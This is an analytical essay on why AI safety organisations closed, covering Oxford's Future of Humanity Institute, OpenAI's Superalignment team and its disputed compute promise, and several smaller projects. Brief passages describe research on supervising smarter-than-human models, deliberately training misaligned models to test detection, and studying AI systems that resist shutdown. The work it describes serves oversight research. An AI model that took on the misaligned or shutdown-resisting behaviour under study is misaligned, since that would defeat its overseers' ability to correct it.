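Reputational damage is the easiest explanation to test. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed about two years after the freeze, and Bostrom's email became public a few months later. Neither event can have caused the freeze, but either might have influenced the faculty's decision about contracts in late 2023.

Oxford told Bostrom that his email had played no part in the closure, but it had just cleared him and could hardly have said otherwise. It had condemned the email's views in the strongest terms when the email came out, and a biosecurity researcher who resigned soon afterward publicly criticized Bostrom's "careless attitude" to social justice. The affair also left FHI without a negotiator that year.

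Faculty hostility fits the dates better, but the dates can't distinguish it from a response to FHI's rapid growth. Bostrom told Ough that new rules and procedures were introduced in 2019 and 2020 "to throw sand into the gears", and that he wished he had closed FHI himself at that point. Timpson had become chair in 2018, the same year that Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to FHI, which then began to hire quickly. A chair who disliked FHI might have tightened the rules, but so might one who had nothing against it and suddenly had far more contracts to process.

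Any hostility toward FHI would also need explaining. One former staff member wondered whether academics had resented FHI's success, but years of irritation over missing paperwork would explain it equally well. The faculty occasionally negotiated exceptions to the hiring freeze, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted to be rid of FHI.

The explanation that FHI was poorly managed has the best support from people who were there. The researcher who joined in 2021 quoted a resignation letter, evidently Cotton-Barratt's, that blamed the hiring and fundraising problems on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty". But Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaints were about FHI's earlier years, and the faculty tolerated the institute until 2020. If FHI had always been careless with administration, that alone can't explain why the faculty acted when it did.

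The obvious change is that FHI grew. If three researchers forget their risk assessments, someone in the faculty office can sort it out in an afternoon, but with 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, this becomes a large part of someone's job. Sandberg thought FHI had failed to adapt its internal structure to its size, and wrote on his blog that the same was true of its external relations.

FHI and the faculty also came to value different things. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its early years FHI had to produce both, because its funding depended on work that other academics would recognize. Sandberg counted 40 journal papers by its very small team between November 2005 and July 2007. After 2017, Open Philanthropy's money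 came with far fewer obligations, so FHI no longer had to produce both. It was moving away from what the faculty valued while becoming larger than the faculty, with many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

The institute and the faculty also disagreed about how much a delay mattered. Bostrom has argued that the future could contain so many happy lives that any delay in getting there wastes an astronomical amount of value. Ough suggested that people who take this argument seriously may see inefficiency as a profound wrong. Bostrom caricatured the faculty as hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy, waiting 40 years for that person to retire, and then hiring another.

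A combination of causes fits the evidence best. The two organizations had always wanted different things, Bostrom did little to ease the tension, and fast growth after 2018 made a minor problem serious. Hostility probably developed as a result and then made the relationship harder to repair. This is an inference from incomplete evidence, and a single memo from the faculty could overturn it. Ord told the gathering at the pub that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that more than one of its problems would have been enough to cause it.

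### The institute down the corridor

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which also worked on large questions about doing good, was in the same faculty as FHI and shared a building and some funders with it. GPI outlived FHI but has since closed too. Comparing the two is mostly useful for ruling out explanations for FHI's closure.

One theory was that FHI had to stop hiring only because of a general pause in university hiring during the pandemic. The researcher who joined in 2021 rejected this because GPI was able to recruit long after FHI had to stop. The researcher also disputed a suggestion that GPI could recruit only by hiring through an outside foundation, since its staff were, as far as the researcher knew, university employees.

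Another theory is that the faculty disliked effective altruism, a movement Ord helped found that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. A former employee of a charity in FHI's building told Ough that the university seemed to be acting on personal grudges against the movement. But the faculty let GPI keep hiring, even though it employed William MacAskill, the movement's other best-known founder. A general prejudice against the movement should have hurt both institutes.

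GPI is less useful for determining whether poor management or a mismatch of values led to FHI's closure, because it differed from FHI in both respects. Ough described it as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand. It also had different leaders, and it was younger, so there had been less time for friction to develop. A better comparison would be an institute that was as unconventional as FHI but well managed, and Oxford's philosophers don't seem to have had one.

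### The missing side

Little new evidence has appeared since Ough's book. Bostrom's own comments support more than one explanation. He told Ough in 2024 that the end was a relief because he had expected the faculty to let FHI "bleed out". On his website he wrote that FHI had basically served its purpose, now that many more people supported such work, and he mentioned the stifling bureaucracy only in parentheses. That may be his considered view, or he may have been describing a defeat graciously.

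By April 2024 Bostrom was listing himself as principal researcher at a new organization, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. The company dates from August 2023, some months before the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew FHI staff contracts. People close to Bostrom were apparently already preparing to work outside Oxford, which makes it a little harder to say whether the faculty or Bostrom's group initiated the split.

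The researcher who joined in 2021 said that the faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022. Someone else suggested that this was a routine review of every department, but the researcher was confident that it concerned only FHI, partly because of an email from the faculty. The researcher never heard the result. The review is the document most likely to settle which explanation is correct, because it would normally record what the faculty thought was wrong and whether it offered FHI a way to fix it.

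As of late 2026, neither the review nor any minutes about the freeze are easy to find publicly. Anyone can request them, because Britain's freedom of information law covers universities. But the law protects some personal information, and much of the file is probably about Bostrom.

Sandberg's report answers two of the five questions, what people tried and what they found, in great detail but from a friendly point of view. The cost is only partly known because the grants are public but the spending isn't. Several people's recollections contain plenty of advice on what FHI should have done differently, such as courting the faculty earlier, building a management structure before growing, or leaving Oxford by 2020. This advice is scattered, however, and most of it lacks the specific incidents that would show how to follow it.

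The question of why FHI closed has drawn more answers than any other, nearly all of them from people who worked there or admired it. The main gap is the faculty's own reasoning, including what it thought FHI was doing wrong in 2020, what it asked FHI to change, and whether anything could still have saved the institute by late 2023.

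## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024, and what OpenAI said afterwards

Journalists covered the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team far more closely than anyone covered the end of MIRI's program. Within days of the team's closure in May 2024, the public knew why one of its two leaders had resigned and which executives had turned down the team's requests for computing power. Nearly all of this came from people who had fallen out with the company or wouldn't give their names. OpenAI has explained little, and in some later statements it changed the promise it had made when it set up the team.

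### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, who had worked at FHI. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years, by July 2027.

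The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast computing power to have it help align more capable systems. First, the team needed a training method for tasks too difficult for people to judge, which would rely partly on AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would then search automatically for problems in the trained system's behavior and inner workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether its methods caught the worst cases.

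According to a footnote, the team would succeed only if it convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem. Sutskever and Leike hoped that, if the team fell short, its findings would still help the community "plan appropriately". MIRI's 2018 announcement had expressed no such hope.

OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for use over the four years. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialized chips. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike said on Twitter that this was not a small amount, and that he said most of his previous team had joined the new one.

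People interpreted the compute promise differently from the start. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured over the next four years. For a fast-growing company, that could be far more than a fifth of what it had in July 2023.

### Weak models as teachers

The team's main published result came out in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied how people could supervise a model smarter than they are. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Leike had helped develop, stops working if a model writes a million lines of complicated code and nobody can tell whether it is safe to run. The researchers had no superhuman model, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

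They began by training the small model on correct answers to a task, then recorded its answers to new questions, mistakes included. Next they trained the large model, the "student", on those flawed answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this the ceiling. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

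PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

In one of the smaller experiments, on recognizing what is in a photograph, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time and the student 60.7 percent, while the student's ceiling was 63.7 percent. The student recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 percentage points, a PGR of about 58 percent. A more capable student was right 64.2 percent of the time, but its ceiling was 74.9 percent, so its PGR was only about 42 percent.

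A student model can outperform its supervisor, which is a little surprising. The researchers explained that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its earlier training, so the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task to do. But the student risks also learning the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy those mistakes.

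To discourage copying, the researchers gave the student a different loss:

loss = (1 − α) × (disagreement with the supervisor) + α × (disagreement with the student's own firm answers)

For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor labels a statement false, but the student predicts that it is probably true. The first term pushes the student toward "false", and the second favors the student's own prediction. The researchers tested this method on 22 language tasks, using their smallest supervisor to train GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. The median PGR rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

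Results on other tasks were much worse. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced a PGR close to zero, although training a series of increasingly large models, each on the previous one's answers, helped. In reward modeling, or predicting which of several chatbot answers people will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. Extra training on the text of the conversations added 10 to 20 percentage points. The weak reward modeling result matters more than the strong one on language tasks, because OpenAI used reward models in aligning ChatGPT.

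Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in practice. They also gave two reasons why their experiments might be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 had also probably seen people answer similar questions during its earlier training, whereas a superhuman model may never have seen examples of superhuman work. The photograph experiment was partly a response to the second problem, because its student models hadn't seen any labels before.

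An appendix covers methods that didn't work, such as having the student rephrase each question and give consistent answers. The researchers also released their code. Someone with similar ideas can learn more from this about which to avoid than from anything MIRI has published about its undisclosed program.

The experiments are now three years old, but other researchers continued the work after the team closed. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) lists open problems, including how to tell which information from a weaker supervisor is useful. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains the method and the PGR measure but describes substantial generalization as a challenging goal that needs more study.

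### The end in May 2024

The team had lost one of its leaders before the paper came out. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Sutskever voted with the majority. Staff rebelled, Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's investigation for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Sutskever never went back to work after that and had no further role in directing the team.

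Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

On 17 May Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that in recent months his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

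Leike had made a similar complaint in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, when he emailed board members that the company was putting product and revenue first, capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz quoted the complaint in a 2026 investigation for The New Yorker, which Readwise reproduces. Leike sent the email before the board fired Altman, so the disagreement predated his departure.

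OpenAI described the closure as a reorganization. In a statement to Bloomberg, quoted in Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*, OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company achieve its safety goals. It also said that this change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the breakup began before Leike resigned and may have been one of his reasons for leaving. But no public document settles the order of events, and his resignation may instead have prompted the closure.

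Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They stressed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn interpreted this emphasis as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing the models OpenAI was developing.

Altman and Brockman presented this as their general approach to safety, though it could be a good reason to close a team devoted to systems that didn't exist yet. In Kahn's account of their reply, they didn't explain what would happen to the four-year goal.

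Outsiders disagreed about what the closure meant. A commentator at Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. This goes further than the evidence, since a company can take a risk seriously and still give its scarce chips to products. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, raised the opposite possibility, that safety researchers who work alongside the people building new models may hear about problems sooner and find it easier to get their ideas used. But once they are spread across the company, nobody in particular is responsible for the four-year goal.

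### Whether OpenAI delivered the compute

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received the promised compute. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

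In a later investigation by Farrow and Marantz, reproduced by Readwise, four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated that it got only between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest chips. The researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

These figures don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team didn't know whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

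Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 300 a year later (both numbers are invented). If it owed the team 5 units a year, the team's share would be less than 2 percent of the later total, about what the team reportedly got. If it owed 20 units a year, the share would be nearly 7 percent. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could technically still keep its promise by July 2027.

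The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the percentages are. A company that intended to deliver the compute later could have told the team when to expect it. Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, one of the executives deciding on the team's requests didn't think OpenAI could keep its promise.

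Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after the fight over Altman's job, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said that the shortage had existed from the start. The first account suggests that the team suffered because its most powerful member had lost a power struggle. Murati's reported remark better fits the second, which suggests that OpenAI publicly promised the compute without a plan to provide it.

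Most of these people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. At the time, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company or even mention that the agreement existed. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. Until then, former employees who wrote a postmortem could have lost a lot of money.

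Saunders (2024), a former researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

### A broader promise

In July 2024 five senators asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their wording was broader than the original promise, which concerned superintelligence. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would honor the commitment (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman repeated it the next day in a post that NDTV quoted.

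| Statement | Share of compute | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% of what it had secured by then | Solving superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% of what it had secured | AI safety across the company | Multiple years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts "across the entire company" | None given |

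Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always meant the 20 percent compute commitment to cover the whole company, not one team. He was partly right, because the original announcement said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also distinguished the new effort from OpenAI's existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and bias. Under the later wording, that existing work could count toward the 20 percent, so OpenAI could keep its promise without devoting any more compute to superintelligence. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the commitment under either reading without figures for how it divides its compute.

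### How news of later closures came out

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI, in October 2024. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced the closure on his Substack. NBC DFW reported that he said he was leaving because he thought he could do more useful and less biased research elsewhere, and because he had done what he set out to do at OpenAI. Quartz reported that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's chief economist and the other members would join other teams. Brundage's reasons for leaving don't explain why the company couldn't find someone else to lead the team.

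In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former member of the Readiness team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that she said the team's concerns included a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. According to Courthouse News, she left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams. Musk's lawyers called her to support their case, so they had little reason to ask about anything that reflected well on the company.

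OpenAI created the smaller Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team's closure in early 2026 became public through Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist".

In its denial during the dispute over the Preparedness team, OpenAI named Saachi Jain as the executive in charge of the work, which Constantin noted it hadn't done before. In all of these cases, the public first heard from a departing employee or the press, and OpenAI's explanations mostly covered where the staff or the work had gone.

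### What OpenAI has left unanswered

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an assessment of the four-year plan. In September 2026 its original announcement was still online, with no note that the team had closed. There may be no internal assessment either. After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI hired a law firm to review the events around his firing. People involved told Farrow and Marantz that the firm gave its findings orally and never wrote a report. One of the two board members who oversaw the review said a report hadn't been needed.

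The team's researchers have answered two of the five questions, what they tried and what they found, at least for the work they published. Burns and colleagues reported their failures as well as successes. It is much harder to find out how far the team got toward an automated alignment researcher, the center of its plan, or what the more ambitious ideas were that one of Kahn's sources said it lacked the compute to pursue.

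OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much the Superalignment team cost. If the team had about 25 members throughout its ten months, it used roughly 20 years of researchers' working time, as well as an unknown amount of compute. Leike has explained why he left, and anonymous colleagues have supported him, but the company has given little more than a sentence about integration to explain why it closed the team.

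Nobody at OpenAI has publicly said what the company should have done differently. Kahn's reporting suggests that one inexpensive improvement would have been to promise a fixed number of chip-hours for each year and name the team that would receive them. Leike would then have known by the first quarterly review whether the company was keeping its promise.

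## Smaller projects that explained why they ended, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, four AI safety projects much smaller than FHI or the Superalignment team stopped work, and someone from each publicly explained why. The explanations range from a few paragraphs in a comment thread to a long post with technical appendices. All have gaps, but they show what an ordinary postmortem in this field can contain when the author doesn't need permission to publish it.

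### A startup overtaken by GPT-4

In early 2021 Søren Elverlin, a software developer, began to think that advanced AI might arrive sooner than he had expected. He didn't feel competent to do technical alignment research, so he looked for another way to help and started a company called AISafety.com with three colleagues. *Retrospective* (Elverlin, May 2023) describes how the company failed.

The company planned to automate office work for businesses using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and to get data for alignment research in return. Elverlin had noticed that GPT-3 failed at tasks that called for some strategy. For example, when a customer asks whether a very profitable order can arrive by a certain date, and it would just miss that date, a sensible employee bends the usual procedure. The team couldn't get GPT-3 to do that. Elverlin suspected that language models in general couldn't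 reason strategically, which would have affected his estimate of when they would become dangerous.

Elverlin put in about $55,000 of his own money, took no salary and paid his colleagues modestly. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker that supports many small AI safety projects, added $50,000. A large company that wanted to remain anonymous paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary product that checked Word documents. The product didn't generate the data he wanted, but he hoped it would lead to a bigger contract to sort the emails in a shared mailbox and assign the work.

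By mid-April 2023, after 18 months, he had three reasons to stop. The client's own automation department had started a rival project, which the client was clearly going to choose. Microsoft seemed to be preparing to build language models into Office. Experiments with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 had failed at the strategic tasks simply because it wasn't very capable, so the research was unlikely to turn up anything interesting.

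The result with GPT-4 is a finding as well as a reason to end the project. In reply to a reader, Elverlin called his old theory "now falsified". He didn't report how many tasks the team had tried or how often each model succeeded, so nobody can check the result closely. Still, he could say that his theory was wrong, which Soares couldn't say about MIRI's. He was lucky that another company released a better model, which made his theory easy to test.

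Elverlin had also kept the startup as quiet as he could because he strongly objected to making AI more capable. He reported that the secrecy made it much harder to raise money and find customers. MIRI's leaders shared his worry about making AI more capable and predicted similar problems when they announced their own secrecy policy, but Elverlin also described the problems after they had happened.

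He had also estimated his chances beforehand. In November 2021 he gave the startup a 20 percent chance of success, and his colleagues agreed. In his application to LTFF, he put the chance of failure at 60 percent, which seems to imply a 40 percent chance of success. He may have been more hopeful when he wrote it, or he may not have counted a partial success as a failure. Applicants also have a reason to be optimistic. Still, LTFF knew when it made the grant that the startup would probably fail.

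One lesson in Elverlin's account is that he was doing far too much of the work for a team of four, which he thought should have warned him. The most practical lesson came from a reader, who asked why the team hadn't begun with a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which people do by hand the work that software will later do for customers. That would have shown whether companies wanted the service before anyone built it. Elverlin answered that speed was a large part of what he was selling, but that the customer would probably have accepted a slow start. The team might then have "failed faster, which is highly desirable".

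The website that hosts the graveyard of discontinued projects is now called AISafety.com, and Elverlin is one of its leaders.

### AI Safety Support and the donor who waited

AI Safety Support gave most of its explanation only because somebody asked. The group published a newsletter and a popular page of links, offered newcomers conversations and free health coaching, and handled money for projects that had no legal entity of their own. In the short post announcing its indefinite pause, its head wrote that lack of funding was part of the decision but not the only factor. A reader then asked for "a bit more of a postmortem".

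The head replied that both burnout and lack of money were to blame. LTFF was the funder that had kept the group waiting, and a few days after announcing the pause, the head learned that LTFF was itself short of money. The long wait was, if anything, a good sign, because LTFF would already have rejected an application below its usual standard.

A few weeks earlier, the head had been talking to an individual donor who could have funded the group's work for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because LTFF hadn't decided whether to fund the group. The donor assumed that LTFF had plenty of money and so must have some private concern. If the head had known about LTFF's finances, the donor might have helped both the group and LTFF. The head asked funders to communicate better, which would help applicants even if decisions took just as long.

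Another commenter thought the group had closed only because it lacked funding, since unpaid people tend to leave. The head's explanation was slightly different, but months of waiting for a decision could easily have caused some of the burnout, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The reply leaves out what the group cost, how many people it helped and whether they went on to do useful work. Several readers thanked the group warmly, but people who got nothing out of it had little reason to comment.

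### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strict AI laws for about two years and closed in 2025. A former employee wrote a long personal account of the closure, and the executive director wrote a series of seven posts about AI advocacy and the people who fund it.

CAIP wanted the government to license advanced AI systems after independent auditors had evaluated them. It also drafted more modest bills on cybersecurity, whistleblowers and safety planning. Its staff met with congressional staff more than 400 times and held eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. The former employee wrote that "we don't really know" what effect this had. The best evidence of an effect may be that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, including one that expanded the powers of a safety office.

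CAIP closed because it ran out of money, and the former employee considered three possible reasons for this: CAIP may not have been very effective, funders may have set too high a bar for advocacy, and the funding system may favor research. The author was fairly specific about CAIP's mistakes. It hired too quickly, which left some people in jobs that didn't suit them and the team lacking technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, which contributed to two founding members leaving early.

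The former employee began the account believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy. Several people who knew the funders well said that CAIP's difficulties came mostly from its own shortcomings, and the author moved some way toward their view. Readers can rarely see an insider's explanation change like this, and it makes the account more trustworthy.

The executive director blamed the funders more. In an online discussion of CAIP's funding crisis, he said he had talked to several donors and was still confused about why they had declined. He suggested one possible factor was the departure of his co-founder, Thomas Larsen, in the spring of 2024, less than a year after they started. He later agreed with a reader's theory that funders had given this departure far too much weight, and wrote that Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons".

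His earlier description of those reasons doesn't really support this. He had said that Larsen found political change harder than expected, thought CAIP too weak to achieve its mission before superintelligence arrived, and wanted to spend more time on research and writing. The last reason is private, but the other two amount to a co-founder's judgment that the plan wouldn't work, which funders had good reason to take seriously. The director agreed that CAIP would most likely fail, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify trying.

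At least one major donor had told CAIP's director that it judged advocacy by estimating how much good a group's proposed laws would do if they passed, and then how close they had come to passing. He didn't see why this should count against CAIP, whose proposed laws were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good.

The answer depends on how much CAIP changed the odds. Suppose a licensing law is worth 100 points and CAIP raises its chance of passing from 1 to 1.1 percent, while another group raises the chance of a law worth 10 points from 30 to 35 percent. CAIP has then contributed 0.1 points and the other group 0.5. If CAIP had raised the chance to 2 percent, it would have contributed 1 point and been the better choice. These numbers are invented, and the difference between 1.1 and 2 percent is far too small to measure by counting meetings. The director and the donor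 could therefore disagree in good faith, and the director offered no estimate that might have settled the matter.

The former employee also estimated that about 2.5 percent of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, or roughly $20 million of $800 million a year, but thought anything from 1 to 15 percent was possible. Funding favors research partly because of US tax law. Donations to groups that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't make them.

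Other advocacy groups did find money, though, so a general bias against advocacy can't fully explain what happened to CAIP. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, supported several of them and had backed CAIP more than once. Not everyone outside CAIP thought poorly of it, either. An independent donor's *Where I Am Donating in 2024* listed it among the top candidates, along with MIRI.

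Some readers suspected that donors with ties to AI companies didn't want to pay for pressure on those companies. The former employee doubted that profit was the motive and thought it more likely that some funders trusted the companies to act responsibly. Nobody in the discussion gave direct evidence for either explanation.

The former employee's account doesn't include a budget for CAIP. But one of the employee's last jobs there was to compile internal documents for anyone who wants to start a successor, and these could be more useful to a founder than a public postmortem.

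### Coordinal's last month of experiments

Coordinal Research, which its founder Ronak Mehta wound down in 2026, came closest of the four to answering all five questions. Mehta wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would ask, for example, to repeat a published experiment with one change, and Coordinal's system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report. He expected AI to speed up research whatever he did, and he wanted safety research to benefit sooner.

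Mehta started in the fall of 2024, and in 2025 an investor paid $125,000 for future shares. He split with one co-founder in October 2025 and with another in January 2026. He deliberately said little about why, and showed both of them his account before publishing it.

In early 2026 he made a last effort to prove that automated research was possible. He ran the system on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR. A basic starting solution scores 0 and a good reference solution scores 1, but scores can go higher. Over a month, after spending about $30,000 on computing, Coordinal raised its average score from 0.547 to 1.624.

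This was a real improvement, but the average makes it look more uniform than it was. Mehta reported that the system scored significantly above the reference on only three of the seven tasks. A few high scores can raise an average a lot. For example, hypothetical scores of 3 on three tasks and 0.6 on the other four would average 1.63. He also removed outliers, and he had tuned the system on these same tasks over 17 full runs and about 77 single-task tests, so it might have done less well on other tasks. Newer AI models had matched or beaten the results by the time he published them.

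The product went badly. In February a friend tried the app and couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta was burned out by then and decided to continue only if someone paid for the work. He sent Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) a one-year budget of $1 million, including $250,000 for computing. It turned him down in April, citing too little research experience. He had already moved on mentally, so the refusal mainly confirmed that Coordinal was over.

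Mehta thought he should have concentrated on the benchmark six to ten months earlier and ignored the platform. AI companies kept releasing their own versions of the tools he was building, faster than a small outside group could. He had also been trying to be manager, research engineer and cloud engineer at once, and he rarely showed his work to anyone because he never thought it was ready.

His most interesting lesson is that a small grant may do more harm than good. More than half of the $125,000 had to go to computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't pay two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. He argued that such a grant can keep a founder trying without paying for the work itself. This is plausible, but his own results count against it a little. The month of experiments that impressed him most cost about a quarter of what the investor had given him, so a small grant would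 have been enough for the test, if not for the company. He also admitted that he had been too frugal early on.

Another of Mehta's lessons was that he should have made up rough numerical estimates for funders of how much Coordinal would reduce the risk from AI. He had refused because he considered such estimates meaningless. A reader replied that refusing was reasonable, because invented numbers are too arbitrary to guide a decision. Mehta answered that one potential funder had turned Coordinal down because the estimates were missing. He had also come to think that making them could be useful practice for the person doing it.

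Even this account doesn't give Coordinal's total cost. Mehta paid for some of the computing himself and worked mostly without pay. He estimated that his three jobs would have paid nearly $1 million a year at industry rates.

### The Global Priorities Institute's closing page

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), FHI's neighbor at Oxford, closed at the end of July 2025. The history now on its website contrasts sharply with Mehta's account. It describes seven years of research on how to do the most good, 20 academic workshops, a summer fellowship, and a program for young economists that sent people to Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, followed by a very long list of publications. AI was only one of GPI's subjects, but its philosophers studied risks from AI, including how to design systems that won't resist being shut down.

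The page lists GPI's considerable achievements but no costs, mistakes or reason for the closure. The history states only that GPI closed and that interested researchers will continue some of the work.

A lack of money doesn't obviously explain the closure. The EA Forum entry *Global Priorities Institute* reports that GPI began in 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. Its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* reported that the research teams were still growing. Sometime after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants, totaling £2,395,000, for GPI's running costs.

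GPI's director came closest to an explanation when she answered a reader's question about the research plans GPI published in November 2024. She was leaving for personal reasons, and a colleague would take over as acting director. She acknowledged that money was harder to get than before, but said the reader had described GPI's finances misleadingly. For example, GPI had cut back one of its fellowships mainly because it took too much of the researchers' time. She also wrote that researchers elsewhere were now doing most of the work in the field, which she took as a sign that the field had matured.

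Tighter funding, the loss of a director and a field that no longer needed a central institute could each help explain GPI's closure. But the director was answering a question about research plans, months before the closure, and may not have known it was coming. It also isn't clear whether the Faculty of Philosophy, which had closed FHI the year before, had any part in the decision.

| Project | What people tried | Cost | Findings | Why it ended | What to do differently |
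|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.com | Yes | Mostly | Briefly | Yes | Partly |
| AI Safety Support | Partly | No | No | Yes | Mainly advice to funders |
| CAIP | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, with competing theories | Partly |
| Coordinal | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

These authors covered cost less well than anything else, even when they were otherwise frank. That is odd, because cost should be the easiest thing to look up in their financial records, and a budget would embarrass them less than much of what they did publish.

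### How far to trust the authors

Elverlin received the grant he applied for, so he had no funder to blame. In the other three accounts, funders get much of the blame. That may be fair, but rejected applicants never see the applications that beat theirs, so they are poorly placed to judge whether a funder chose well. Some of the writers also had something to gain. The former CAIP employee was urging readers to donate to advocacy groups, and Mehta wanted funders to support founders for longer at a time.

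Authors who blame themselves aren't necessarily more reliable. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a program that drew 298 applicants and in which participants would spend up to five weeks on the hardest part of alignment. A lot went wrong, which the organizer attributed mostly to "fixable mistakes". That explanation is candid, but both it and the complaint that funders wouldn't pay imply that the idea was sound and deserves another attempt. Admitting that a project had stopped being worth doing is harder. Elverlin did this when GPT-4 disproved his theory, and Mehta came close when he saw AI companies building the same tools.

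The funders' reasons for these decisions are mostly available only secondhand. The head of AI Safety Support reported LTFF's shortage of money, CAIP's director described one donor's way of judging laws, and Mehta reported Coefficient Giving's refusal. All three had reason to be unhappy with the funders they described.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a member of Open Philanthropy's team for catastrophic risks, tried to correct what he considered increasingly common misconceptions about what the team funds and why. He said the team regularly recommended that several funders support policy work aimed at conservative audiences, so it can't have been opposed to all attempts to influence policy.

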